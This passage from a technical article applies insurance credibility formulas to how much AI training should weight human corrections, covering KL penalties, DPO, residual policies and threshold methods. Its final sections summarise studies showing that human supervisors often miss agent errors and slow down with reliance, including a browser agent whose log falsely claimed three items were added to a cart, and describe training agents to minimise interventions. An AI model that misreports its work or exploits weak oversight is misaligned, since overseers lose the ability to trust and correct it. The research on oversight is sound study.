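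Developers could choose k by calculating estimates from earlier corrections with several values of k and keeping the value whose estimates best predict later corrections. The averages must exclude those later corrections. When Morris chose the constant that minimised error on the training data, it fell to the lowest value allowed, so each company's own record got almost all the weight. Error on later data was only 3% lower than with the standard estimate.

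### Pooling across contexts

The three contexts have an average offset of 0.3 m, so the prior policy seems to pass too close in general. The remaining weight, 1 − Z, should go to this shared offset:

estimated offset = Z × context's average offset + (1 − Z) × 0.3

The results are +0.30 m in A, +0.02 m in B and +0.58 m in C. In a fourth context with no corrections, Z is zero and the estimate is +0.3 m, so the robot would pass people there at 0.9 m. Without pooling, it would keep passing them too closely, at the inherited 0.6 m, until someone corrected it.

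This is the best single estimate, but it is uncertain because it rests on only three contexts. The standard error of the shared offset is 0.17 m, and a 90% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.8 m. The estimate also comes only from places where people made corrections, and they may have been content with the robot's behaviour elsewhere. Developers should want evidence from many more contexts before changing that behaviour everywhere.

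When the contexts have different numbers of corrections and the average is weighted by those numbers, the contexts with the most corrections dominate it. Morris found this in the insurance data, where the average mostly reflected large companies and was about 6% too high for small companies and 26% too high for medium-sized ones. Van Rijn and colleagues instead weight each group's average by its credibility, which reduces the influence of large groups. In the example where C has only two corrections, this gives a shared offset of 0.29 m instead of 0.24 m.

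Pooling can also have more than one level. Ohlsson groups car models by brand, so a new model from a well-known brand starts with a rate based on the brand's record. Similarly, a hospital corridor without corrections could take its offset from the other corridors in that hospital, and a new hospital could take its offset from all the buildings where the robot works.

Some developers may prefer not to shift the prior policy, for instance because their training method pulls the agent towards its original behaviour. In that case the shared error has to go into the formula for k. In the derivation of Z, the cost of relying on the prior policy was (1 − Z)² times the average squared difference between what it does and what people want. If those differences have a mean of m and a variance of τ², their average square is τ² + m², so:

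k = s² / (τ² + m²)

With the robot's earlier values and m = 0.3 metres, k falls from 4 to 0.16 / (0.04 + 0.09) = 1.2. Four corrections then have a weight of 0.76 instead of 0.5.

If the developers know m, shifting the prior policy is still better than using the smaller k. After four corrections, the typical error is 14 cm with the shift, 17 cm with the smaller k but no shift, and 21 cm with no shift and k kept at 4. The shift helps most in contexts without corrections, where the smaller k has no effect. There the typical error is 20 cm with the shift and 36 cm without it.

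### How much an error in k matters

Since estimates of k are often poor, it matters how much a wrong value costs. Mahler starts from the fact that the expected squared error is a parabola in Z, with its lowest point at the right weight. Near the bottom the curve is almost flat. If the weight is wrong by ΔZ, the expected squared error rises by this proportion:

relative increase = (ΔZ)² / [Z(1 − Z)]

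He then supposes that the estimate of k is T times its true value and looks for the number of corrections at which this does the most harm. The worst case is when that number equals the estimated k, so that the estimated weight is one half. The increase there is:

largest increase = (T − 1)² / 4T

| Error in k | Largest increase in expected squared error | Largest increase in typical error |
|---|---|---|
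| Factor of 1.5 | 4% | 2% |
| Factor of 2 | 12.5% | 6% |
| Factor of 3 | 33% | 15% |
| Factor of 10 | about 200% | 74% |

The limits are the same whether the estimate of k is too high or too low. If the robot's true k is 4 but developers use 40, then after 40 corrections they give the corrections a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.91, and the typical error is 10 cm instead of 6 cm.

Developers therefore need to know k only to the right order of magnitude. The log with three contexts may not be enough for that, since its confidence interval for k extends down to about a twentieth of the estimate. Mahler's result also applies only to the average over all contexts and assumes that the rest of the model is correct. It doesn't limit the harm from biased corrections, or from using one k where different contexts need different values.

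### Letting the weight vary by context

Using a single k assumes that corrections are equally informative everywhere. In practice, people may agree closely about narrow corridors and hardly at all about open squares. Morris found similarly large differences among insurers. A single constant for all 96 companies was 17,547, in units of premium, while separate estimates were 577 for small companies, 9,163 for medium-sized ones and 51,360 for large ones. A typical small company got a weight of 0.16 with the shared constant and 0.85 with its group's constant.

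Separate constants split the data further, so Morris proposes a smooth alternative called logistic credibility. In terms of corrections, the weight is:

Z = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b log n))

With b = 1 and a = −log k, this equals n / (n + k). If b is below 1, the weight rises more slowly with n, as it would if later corrections mostly repeated the errors of earlier ones. Developers can add other features to the sum inside the exponent, such as corridor width or the number of people who made corrections, and estimate their effects from the data.

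On two later years of insurance data, Morris's full model had a prediction error 25% lower than the standard formula, with a 90% interval from 7% to 42%. Part of this improvement came from the flexible weights, and part from discounting old data and adjusting the average for company size. Using separate constants for the three size groups, with no other change, reduced the error by 6% overall but by 41% for small companies. A standard formula with separate fixes for all three problems came within 2.5% of the full model. For a robot, a separate k for each of a few broad types of place might therefore achieve much of the benefit.

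Logistic credibility needs the exposure and average result of each context in several successive periods, preferably five or more. Morris considers 96 companies with three to five years of data each about the minimum for reliably estimating the model's five to eight parameters. He also recommends first checking whether past results predict the next period's at all. A robot's developers could plot later offsets against earlier averages. If the plot shows no upward slope, the corrections provide no basis for treating contexts differently. Including the variability of each company's past results did not help, probably because a short record measures variability too poorly. A context with four corrections is also unlikely to provide a useful k of its own.

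Neural networks can learn more complicated weights. *The Credibility Transformer* (Richman, Scognamiglio and Wüthrich, 2024) uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models. The network turns each fact about a driver, such as age or car brand, into a list of numbers called a token, then combines the tokens using attention weights that add up to one. Richman and colleagues add an extra token and train it to represent the average of all drivers. The weight on this token corresponds to 1 − Z, and the weights on the driver's own tokens together correspond to Z. The network calculates these weights separately for every driver.

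That network weighs a driver's characteristics against the average, but doesn't use the claims of similar drivers when predicting. Padayachy and colleagues extended it to use those claims, which is closer to learning from corrections. The claims from each similar policy get a weight of v / (v + κ), where v is the length of time insured and κ corresponds to k. Developers can set κ or let training find it. Attention then gives more influence to the policies most relevant to the case. The extension also allows predictions for a car brand that was absent from the training data, much as a robot might need to behave well in a new type of building.

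Neither network has a single explicit weight that developers could inspect, and both need far more data. Padayachy and colleagues trained theirs on 610,206 policies with 23,738 claims. At the Munich robot's rate of about one takeover every two and a half minutes, collecting 23,738 corrections would take roughly 1,000 hours of supervised driving. A large fleet could manage this, but a team with one robot and a few dozen corrections has to rely on a shared k and a shared offset.

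## Building the weight into training

In common training methods, developers set the credibility weight Z only indirectly, by choosing other numbers such as a penalty for moving away from the prior policy, the relative size of two terms in a loss function, or the share of human data in each training batch. A little algebra usually shows the weight that each choice implies. In several popular methods, that weight does not grow with the number of corrections.

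### The KL penalty

Many language models go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict which output they prefer, and further training adjusts the language model to earn more of this predicted reward. To keep the model from drifting too far, developers subtract a penalty:

objective = average reward − β × KL(new policy ‖ prior policy)

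The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero if they are identical. Training code estimates it by sampling outputs from the new policy and averaging the logarithm of the ratio of the new policy's probability to the prior policy's. The KL penalty, β, sets how heavily training penalizes each unit of divergence.

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the policy that maximises this objective. Dividing the objective by −β turns the problem into minimising the average of:

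log(new / prior) − reward/β = log[new / (prior × exp(reward/β))]

Apart from a constant, this average is the KL divergence between the new policy and the product prior × exp(reward/β), rescaled so that its probabilities add up to one. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies match. The solution is therefore:

best policy = prior policy × exp(reward/β) / normalising constant

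Suppose the delivery robot can pass at either 0.6 m or 1.0 m. Under the prior policy, it takes the narrower pass 90% of the time and the wider pass 10% of the time. The narrower pass has a reward of 0 and the wider pass has a reward of 1. With β = 1, the probability of the wider pass rises from 10% to 23%. With β = 0.5 it rises to 45%, and with β = 0.25 to 86%.

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the solution as a Bayesian update, with the prior policy as the prior and exp(reward/β) as the evidence. This explains why the penalty is necessary. Without it, the best policy always produces the single output with the highest reward, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. But Korbak and colleagues concede that this view so far offers limited guidance on choosing settings such as β.

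One difficulty is that the solution has no term for the amount of evidence. In an ordinary Bayesian update, every observation multiplies the prior by another factor, so 100 observations move it further than 10. A reward model produces one reward for each output whether it learned from 10 comparisons or 100, and that reward enters exp(reward/β) only once.

### Matching the penalty to the number of corrections

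Suppose the prior policy chooses its passing distance from a normal distribution with mean p and variance σ₀². The reward for passing at distance a is −(a − x̄)²/2c, where x̄ is the average correction and c determines how gently the reward falls on either side of it. The best policy is then proportional to:

exp(−(a − p)²/2σ₀²) × exp(−(a − x̄)²/2βc)

This is the same product of two bell curves as in the Bayesian derivation of the credibility formula, with σ₀² in place of τ² and βc in place of s²/n. The new policy's average distance is therefore Zx̄ + (1 − Z)p, where:

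Z = σ₀² / (σ₀² + βc)

Setting this equal to n/(n + k) and solving for β gives:

β = (σ₀²/c) × (k/n)

The penalty should therefore be inversely proportional to the number of corrections. The table uses the robot's earlier value of k = 4, with σ₀ = 0.1 m and c = 1.

| Corrections (n) | β that gives the right weight | Right weight | Weight if β stays at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
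| 4 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 0.0025 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 36 | 0.0011 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

A fixed β of 0.01 is right only after exactly four corrections. The robot reacts too strongly before that and too weakly afterwards. After 36 corrections that average 1.0 m, it still passes at 0.8 m, and it would do the same after 36,000. Over all contexts, its typical error after 36 corrections is 11 cm instead of 6 cm, and the error can never fall below 10 cm. Someone who saw this robot keep its old habit might wrongly conclude that it needed more corrections.

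The problem disappears if the reward adds up the corrections instead of averaging them. With a reward of −Σ(a − xᵢ)²/2c, the weight becomes n/(n + βc/σ₀²), so a fixed β corresponds to a fixed k of βc/σ₀². For the robot, β = 0.04 would then give k = 4 at every stage. Training code usually averages so that the size of each update doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. Developers should check which their code does before copying a value of β from someone else's.

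Preferences raise the same issue. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy on pairs of outputs. If a fraction q of people prefer output A to output B, the DPO loss is lowest when the odds of A against B have risen by this factor:

(q / (1 − q))^(1/β)

With β = 1, the odds triple whether three people out of four or 300 out of 400 prefer A. With β = 0.1, a value researchers often try, both results multiply the odds by about 59,000. If only one person has compared the two outputs, q is 1 and the loss has no minimum, so it keeps falling as the policy moves further from its prior. Only stopping training early or the influence of other examples then limits the effect of that single comparison.

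### Confidence and accuracy

The formula for β contains σ₀, the spread of the prior policy's actions in one context. This is different from τ, the typical distance between what the policy does and what people want. A policy can be wrong even when it is very consistent, for instance because every demonstrator passed pedestrians at almost exactly 0.6 m.

Suppose σ₀ is 0.02 m instead of 0.1 m, with β still at 0.01. The weight on corrections drops from 50% to 4%, and the robot passes at 0.62 m instead of 0.8 m. The quality of the corrections and the prior policy is unchanged. Lowering β to 0.0004 would restore the weight to 50%, but the same β usually applies to every context. Where σ₀ is 0.1 m, it would give the corrections a weight of 96%.

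The KL penalty therefore protects the prior policy most where its demonstrators agreed with one another. This is sensible if agreement is a sign of accuracy, as it may be for inserting a plug, but less so for social habits, which a whole group of demonstrators may share. Developers can test whether agreement is a sign of accuracy by checking in their log of corrections whether offsets are smaller in contexts where the prior policy's actions vary less. If they aren't, β should differ between contexts.

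*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general limit. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy under the penalty cannot raise or lower the probability of any action by more than a factor of exp(1/β). With β = 0.2 the factor is about 148, so an action that the prior policy takes once in 10,000 times can reach a probability of at most 1.5%, and an action with no prior probability stays at zero. More human feedback cannot change this limit while β stays the same.

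### Inferring only the missing part of the reward

Correcting one action often affects later ones. A robot that moves over early for a pedestrian may not need to brake afterwards. Residual Q-Learning (Li and colleagues) accounts for these effects by adding a residual to the agent's estimate of future reward. *MEREQ* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2024) explains the method and extends it to human interventions.

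The method assumes that the prior policy is good, though slightly random, at maximising some reward r that nobody has written down. Under this assumption, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the total future reward the agent can expect after the action and the temperature α determines how random the policy is. Taking logarithms shows that α × log(probability) equals Q minus an amount that is the same for every action in that situation. The policy's probabilities therefore contain its ranking of the actions, which developers can use without knowing r.

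They then specify a residual reward for whatever the prior policy neglects, such as extra clearance. The algorithm learns a residual value, Q_R, which is the difference that this reward makes to the expected future total. If the new policy has the same temperature as the old one, the result is:

new policy ∝ prior policy × exp(Q_R/α)

This has the same form as the KL solution, with Q_R as the reward and α as the penalty. *Residual Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a version whose total reward is ωr plus the residual reward, so ω sets the importance of the original task. In the passing-distance example, the weight on corrections becomes σ₀²/(σ₀² + ωαc). The product ωα therefore acts as β and should also fall in proportion to k/n. This method also conflates confidence with accuracy, because it treats a very consistent habit as evidence of a very strong reward.

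Residual Q-Learning needs someone to specify the residual reward. Chen and colleagues' algorithm, MEReQ, infers it from interventions. In one experiment, the prior policy drove a simulated car on a motorway, with a reward of 0.4 for high speed and −0.5 for a collision. The human supervisor also wanted it to stay in the right-hand lane. MEReQ takes the first two preferences from the prior policy and learns only the value of the right-hand lane, whereas a standard method would use the interventions to learn how much the supervisor values all three.

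It sets the residual reward to zero at first, then repeats the following steps:

1. The current policy drives while a person watches and takes over when necessary.
2. If the person controls the car for less than a chosen share of the time, such as 5%, training ends.
3. Otherwise, the algorithm compares how much time the car spends in the right-hand lane under human control and in simulated drives by the current policy.
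4. If the human's share is higher, it raises the reward for that lane, updates the policy with Residual Q-Learning, and compares again until the difference is small.

MEReQ needed an average of 654 time steps of human control to reach an intervention rate of 5% with a real person. A method that started from the same policy but inferred the whole reward needed 1,270, and one that started from a random policy needed 2,482. When a real robot arm had to learn to push a wine bottle near its base to avoid knocking it over, the averages were 423, 564 and 879, respectively. Each average comes from only three trials. In a simulated version of the bottle task with eight trials per method, MEReQ's advantage over the method with the same starting policy was well within the margin of error.

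The experiments also suited the method, because Chen and colleagues knew which preference was missing from the prior policy's reward and had a simulator for step 3. Developers of the delivery robot might give the algorithm a feature for clearance when pedestrians are objecting to speed, and it would then attribute the interventions to the wrong cause.

MEReQ uses the prior policy to narrow down what the agent must learn, but does not give that policy a weight of 1 − Z. Step 4 ends when the agent's behaviour matches the human's on average. If clearance is the only feature, the robot's average clearance will match the average correction even after only one correction, so Z is 1. Adding a fixed penalty on the size of the residual reward to the summed likelihood would change Z to n/(n + k), where k increases with the penalty.

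MEReQ treats the early part of each stretch without an intervention as behaviour that the person accepts, and adds it to the human data. If m such samples at the prior policy's distance join n corrections, the average moves only n/(n + m) of the way towards the corrections. The number m therefore acts as k, although nobody chose it for that purpose. Chen and colleagues call this technique a heuristic, and introduced it partly because training was unstable when there were few interventions.

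A later method makes the weight easier to change. *Residual-MPPI* (2024) keeps the prior policy unchanged and applies the residual reward while the robot is running, using a learned model of how the robot moves to plan a short way ahead. In three simulated walking and running tasks, it used 2,000 steps of data to reach rewards comparable to those of a residual policy trained for 4 million steps. Developers could in principle raise the weight after each correction, because they don't have to retrain the policy.

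### Training a residual on takeovers

Res-HIL, an algorithm by Iavorskaia and colleagues, corrects actions directly and works on real robots. Its residual network receives the camera images and the fixed prior policy's proposed action. The network's output starts at zero.

Training then minimises the sum of three terms:

loss = −(expected future reward) + 0.005 × (residual)² + 0.4 × (residual − target)²

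The first term favours actions that lead to success. The second discourages large residuals. The third, the cloning loss, applies only to human data, and its target is the offset.

If the first term had no effect, the best residual would be 0.4/(0.4 + 0.005), or 99%, of the target. This assumes that a situation is as common in the human data as in all the data. If it were ten times rarer there, the share would be 89%. The size penalty is thus very weak compared with the cloning loss, and neither coefficient depends on the number of corrections. To follow the credibility formula, developers would set the size penalty to k/n times the cloning coefficient. With k = 4, the penalty would be 0.4 after four corrections and would fall to 0.005 only after 320.

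However, the human data also include the original demonstrations, which the prior policy learned to imitate, so their target residual is close to zero. If the network cannot distinguish a demonstrated situation from one in which somebody took over, it will learn roughly the average of the two targets. Corrections then have a weight of n/(n + m), where m is the number of demonstration samples from similar situations. The prior policy gets substantial weight where the demonstrations covered the situation and almost none where they didn't, which is reasonable as long as the demonstrators were right.

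Half of every training batch comes from this human data, but one takeover has a limited effect at first. For the peg-insertion task, collecting 20 demonstrations took about six minutes, which is at most 2,500 steps at the robot's rate of seven a second. A ten-second takeover adds 70 steps, so it would make up about 3% of the human half.

Iavorskaia and colleagues tested Res-HIL on five robot tasks. In two, the robot inserted a peg whose starting angle varied a little (easy) or a lot (hard). In the third, it fitted the lid of a vent. In the last two, it routed a cable around a post and plugged it in, using either two or three cameras. The robot trained for 20 minutes on the easy peg task and 45 minutes on the others. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts.

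| Task | Prior policy, 20 demonstrations | Prior policy, 100 demonstrations | Full policy with human help | Residual without human help | Res-HIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg, easy | 36 | 84 | 100 | 4 | 100 |
| Peg, hard | 28 | 60 | 94 | 0 | 96 |
| Vent lid | 44 | 80 | 84 | 0 | 100 |
| Cable, two cameras | 46 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 88 |
| Cable, three cameras | 70 | 92 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The full-policy method, HIL-SERL, learns the whole task from demonstrations, interventions and rewards, without a fixed prior policy. It did nearly as well as Res-HIL on the peg tasks but never completed the cable task, which takes longer and has two stages. The prior policy seems to matter most when the robot is unlikely to discover the whole sequence within the training time.

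The residual method without human help comes from *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies* (2025). It also keeps the prior policy fixed and takes half of each batch from demonstrations. It started with 100 demonstrations, which were enough for an unaided policy to succeed in 60% to 92% of attempts, but its final success rate was only 0% to 4%. It may have needed more than 45 minutes of training. Still, the result shows that keeping the prior policy fixed does not guarantee that its good behaviour survives, because a badly trained residual can cancel it.

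Similarly, when Iavorskaia and colleagues removed the cloning loss on the easy peg task, the agent reached only 20%, well below the 36% the prior policy achieved without further training. By comparison, starting the residual at random instead of at zero only doubled the training time, from 8 minutes to 16. They tried these variations on one task and used the same coefficients, 0.005 and 0.4, for all five tasks. This is good evidence for including a cloning loss, but it doesn't show whether 0.4 is the right weight for it.

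The vent task shows how the prior policy's remaining influence can make an agent both careful and slow. The lid has to go in one edge first, because pushing it straight through the opening could damage the parts. HIL-SERL sometimes pushed it straight through, which explains its 84%. Res-HIL always inserted the edge first, as in the demonstrations. It also kept their slow pace, taking 6.0 seconds per lid, compared with 6.8 for its prior policy and 2.0 for HIL-SERL. Some of HIL-SERL's speed may have come from pushing lids straight through, but Res-HIL was also 0.75 seconds slower on the hard peg task, where no such shortcut existed.

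### Switching at a threshold

Another group of methods keeps the prior policy until there are enough data, then stops using it. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) introduced this approach (SPIBB) for agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded experience. If an action occurs in a given situation fewer times than a set threshold, the new policy gives it the same probability as the prior policy did. It chooses among the remaining actions to maximise the estimated reward.

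In credibility terms, Z is 0 below the threshold and 1 above it. The best time to switch from the prior policy to the corrections is when n reaches k, because the two are then equally accurate. The weighted average's advantage over the threshold rule is also largest at that point. For the delivery robot after 16 corrections, the typical error is 10 cm with the threshold rule and 9 cm with the weighted average.

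A threshold can still be the better choice. It never produces a compromise between passing a pedestrian on the left and passing on the right. It also guarantees, with high probability, that the new policy will earn at most slightly less than the prior policy, by a margin that depends on the threshold. A higher threshold strengthens the guarantee but preserves more of the old behaviour, including its faults. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) replaces the sudden switch with a gradual one, letting the policy move further from its prior as uncertainty falls.

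Both methods require the prior policy's probabilities. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimate them from the recorded behaviour, for cases such as dialogue systems where people supervised the data collection and nobody knows the exact policy. They prove similar guarantees and find little loss of performance. If a corrected agent's log contains takeovers, an estimate based on the whole log will mix the agent's behaviour with its supervisors', and the corrections will count twice, as part of the prior and as evidence against it.

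Counting is also impractical for a language model, which rarely produces the same output twice. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead represents each comparison as a vector of numbers taken from inside the model, and measures uncertainty by how well past comparisons cover the direction of a new one. If every comparison had the same vector, this uncertainty would shrink in proportion to 1/√(λ + n) after n comparisons, where λ is a small constant, so the measure works like a count that also includes similar comparisons.

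Zhang and colleagues use this measure for the opposite purpose to SPIBB. Their algorithm, DEPO, steers the model towards unusual outputs where comparisons are scarce, and collects feedback on them. After three rounds of training, the model's outputs beat the comparison answers 92.8% of the time on a set of general prompts, compared with 91.2% for DPO. Trying unusual outputs carries little risk when another model supplies the feedback, as in this experiment, but may be dangerous near a pedestrian. Developers could instead use the measure to estimate an effective n for each kind of output and set β to match, though Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

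### Evidence on choosing β

Theoretical work on RLHF appears at first to contradict the rule that β should fall as 1/n. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) proves that the error caused by an imperfect reward model is at most a constant times 1/(βn). This bound shrinks as feedback accumulates if β is fixed, but stays constant if β falls as 1/n.

This is because the theorem measures error as the distance from the best policy under the same penalty. For a robot with β fixed at 0.01, that policy passes at 0.8 m, so an algorithm that finds 0.8 m has made no error, although people want 1.0 m. Wu and colleagues measure performance in the same way. Their algorithm's total error grows very slowly, with the logarithm of the number of rounds, but the algorithm also converges on a compromise with the prior policy. Lowering β makes the policy more sensitive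 to noise in the feedback and brings the compromise closer to what people want. These theorems limit the first effect and leave out the second, while the credibility formula balances the two.

The same theoretical analysis also considers a version of the penalty that averages over the prior policy's outputs instead of the new policy's, and sets its β to 1/n, the same rate as in the credibility rule. This choice makes one term of the bound negligible and does not depend on how good the prior policy is, so the agreement is encouraging but does not independently support the value of k. The bounds are also too loose to set β for a few dozen corrections. With rewards between 0 and 1, β = 1 and 36 comparisons, the first theorem's bound is above 100.

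Experiments that vary β usually keep the amount of feedback the same. The win rate of *POPI* (2025), a method for personalising language models, was 54% with β = 0.1, 59% with 0.05 and 64% with 0.01, each with a margin of error of about 5 points. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the final win rates barely differed, at 92.3% with β = 0.1, 92.8% with 0.03 and 92.1% with 0.01. β could still matter in contexts where the prior policy has a fault, because averages over many prompts can hide large differences there.

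Zhang and colleagues also report results after each round, as feedback accumulated. The smallest β was 1.6 points behind the best β in the first round and 0.7 points behind by the third. The largest β led narrowly in the first round, then lost its lead. The k/n rule predicts both changes, but they are small enough to be chance, and the average reward does not show the same pattern.

A direct test would find the best β separately for several amounts of feedback. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) tuned β this way in a small artificial problem with 10 contexts and 10 possible outputs, using between 32 and 65,536 samples, but it did so to compare two training methods fairly rather than to study how β should change. Repeating this with human corrections and reporting the best β for each amount of feedback would show whether the rule holds outside the simple case of normal distributions.

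The formula for a single context leaves out the harm a very low β can do in other contexts. Lambert describes experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which language models learned a new task and lost some of their ability at old ones. The KL divergence from the original model, measured only on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in how much they forgot. A penalty that is right for the corrected context may therefore allow damage elsewhere. A residual on a fixed policy has an advantage here because developers can switch it off in contexts where nobody has made a correction.

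The training method also affects forgetting. In another study that Lambert describes, a model learned to navigate streets using compass directions, and then had to use "left" and "right" instead. Its accuracy on each step was 80.8% before training. Reinforcement learning raised it to 91.8%, while imitation of fixed examples reduced it to 1.3%. According to Shenfeld and colleagues, such differences arise because reinforcement learning trains on the model's own outputs, which keeps each update close to the model's current behaviour. When corrections are few, this is a reason to combine a cloning loss with a reward, as Res-HIL does.

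Until better evidence exists, developers could choose β as they would k, by testing which value leads the agent to predict later corrections best, and then scale it in inverse proportion to the number of corrections. If 0.05 is best with 20 corrections per context, this rule suggests 0.02 with 50. They should repeat the search when they reach 50, because the best value may not have fallen that far if the later corrections are not independent of the earlier ones.

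## Situations in which nobody intervenes

Humans do not correct most of what a supervised agent does, and developers have to decide whether the absence of a correction counts in favour of the prior policy.

A lack of intervention can mean three things. The person may approve of what the agent did, or at least not mind enough to intervene. They may have missed the fault because they were distracted or because it was hard to see. Or nobody may have been watching. Only approval is a reason to trust the prior policy, and the log looks the same in all three cases.

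Insurers have an easier task because they know when each policy was in force. An insured driver who makes no claims for a year is probably a little safer than average, but an insurer learns nothing from the lack of claims by a driver who had no policy. Even for insured drivers the evidence is imperfect, since some pay for a small dent themselves to keep their discount. Likewise, the absence of a correction is evidence about a robot's behaviour only if someone was supervising it at the time.

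### Three silent passes

Suppose developers think there is a 20% chance that the delivery robot passes people too closely in some type of corridor. If it does, every pass there is faulty. The supervisor catches each faulty pass with probability c and never raises a false alarm. The probability of n silent passes is then (1 − c)ⁿ if the flaw exists and 1 if it doesn't, so Bayes' theorem gives:

probability of a flaw = 0.2(1 − c)ⁿ / [0.2(1 − c)ⁿ + 0.8]

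If the supervisor catches half of the faulty passes, three passes without an intervention reduce the probability that the behaviour is faulty from 20% to 0.025 / 0.825, or 3%. If the supervisor catches only one in ten, the same three passes reduce it to 15%, and it would take 20 to reach 3%. If nobody was watching, it stays at 20%. False alarms also weaken the evidence, though less. If the supervisor who catches half the faulty passes also stopped one good pass in ten, the probability after three passes would be 4% instead of 3%.

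This calculation assumes that each pass is a separate chance to catch the fault. Suppose instead there is a 25% chance that nobody watched any of the passes, and otherwise the supervisor had a 50% chance of catching the fault on each one. The probability of a fault is then 8% after three silent passes. It would still be 5.9% after a thousand, because an unwatched robot receives no corrections however many passes it makes.

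The same idea extends to faults that occur only sometimes. In the standard credibility model for counts, a watched pass without a fault enters the record as a zero. If the supervisor catches a share c of faults, n passes are worth only cn fully watched ones, so the weight on the record is:

Z = cn / (cn + k)

Suppose the average context has one fault in five passes and k is 10 passes. If the supervisor catches every fault, then after 40 passes without an intervention Z is 0.8 and the estimate falls to one fault in 25 passes. If the supervisor catches only one fault in ten, Z is 0.29 after the same 40 passes and the estimate falls only to one fault in seven.

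### How often supervisors miss errors

The largest recent test comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

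Anthropic published the test to support an automated check that it sells as part of the product, and the testers weren't working on their own code, so they may have cared less than usual. But ordinary use looks similar. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, although most of these are probably for harmless commands. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests they pay more attention to some questions than to others. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, so the absence of refusals in those sessions isn't evidence that users approved of what the agent did.

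People can also look for errors and still miss them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete short programming tasks with a coding agent. In 71 cases, the agent's code broke a requirement but passed the tests provided. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of these cases. They did some extra checking in 65, but it was often too general to reveal the problem. In five cases, a participant's own test exposed the defect, but the participant didn't recognise it.

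Asking supervisors how sure they were would not have helped much to identify missed defects, because participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they left a defect in place. Time spent was a better guide, since participants averaged 10.8 minutes on the defects they fixed and 5.8 on those they missed. Programming experience also helped, but experience with coding agents did not. The share of defects fixed ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so a single catch rate for all kinds of error would be misleading.

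Better displays don't necessarily help people judge an agent's work more accurately. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied people checking an agent that uses a web browser. One participant believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart, but the cart contained two. A redesigned interface helped 12 participants find errors faster but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent's answer than with the old interface.

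A reliable agent may make its supervisors less attentive. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), 22 people supervised a simulated self-driving car on five trips. The car drove perfectly until the end of the fifth, when it ignored a 10 km/h sign and a construction barrier without warning. Nineteen drivers reacted only after passing the sign. Eight came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, and two drivers hit the barrier. The car had tracked their gaze and warned them whenever they looked away for more than five seconds. In a second group, the car regularly asked drivers to take over in situations it couldn't handle. These drivers trusted it less, and Nkusi and colleagues report that they responded better to the failure.

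Dissanayake and colleagues found a similar pattern. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the pattern holds, a long run of good behaviour makes each further silent pass less informative, and the probability of a flaw falls more slowly than the formula with a fixed c implies.

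Medical studies show that expertise only partly protects people from following wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%, and inexperienced readers' fell from 80% to 20%.

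People don't always defer to machines. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) found that second readers given a wrong first opinion had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision when that opinion came from an AI system instead of a colleague. They may have been more willing to overrule the machine. Catch rates therefore depend on the task and on what the supervisor expects, so developers can't simply copy them from another study.

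The table shows how much they matter, using the same 20% starting probability and assuming each pass is a separate chance to catch the fault.

| Errors | Source | Share caught | Chance of a flaw after three silent passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands, after 50 or more prompts | Anthropic | 5% | 18% |
| Silent defects, with a correct task since the last visible failure | Dissanayake and colleagues | 9% | 16% |
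| Dangerous commands, all sessions | Anthropic | 14% | 14% |
| Silent defects, all tasks | Dissanayake and colleagues | 39% | 5% |
| Silent defects, immediately after a visible failure | Dissanayake and colleagues | 50% | 3% |

Developers can measure their own supervisors' catch rate in the same way, by staging faults at random moments under safe conditions. A small test gives only a rough estimate. If supervisors catch 3 of 20 staged faults, the 90% confidence interval for the catch rate is 4% to 34%, so the probability of a flaw after three passes without an intervention could be from 7% to 18%.

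### Training an agent to avoid interventions

Training methods also need a rule for periods without intervention. MEReQ, for example, counts the early part of each uncorrected stretch as approved behaviour. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler rule, giving a reward of −1 to the action just before an intervention and 0 to every other action. Reinforcement learning then searches for a policy that leads to as few interventions as possible.

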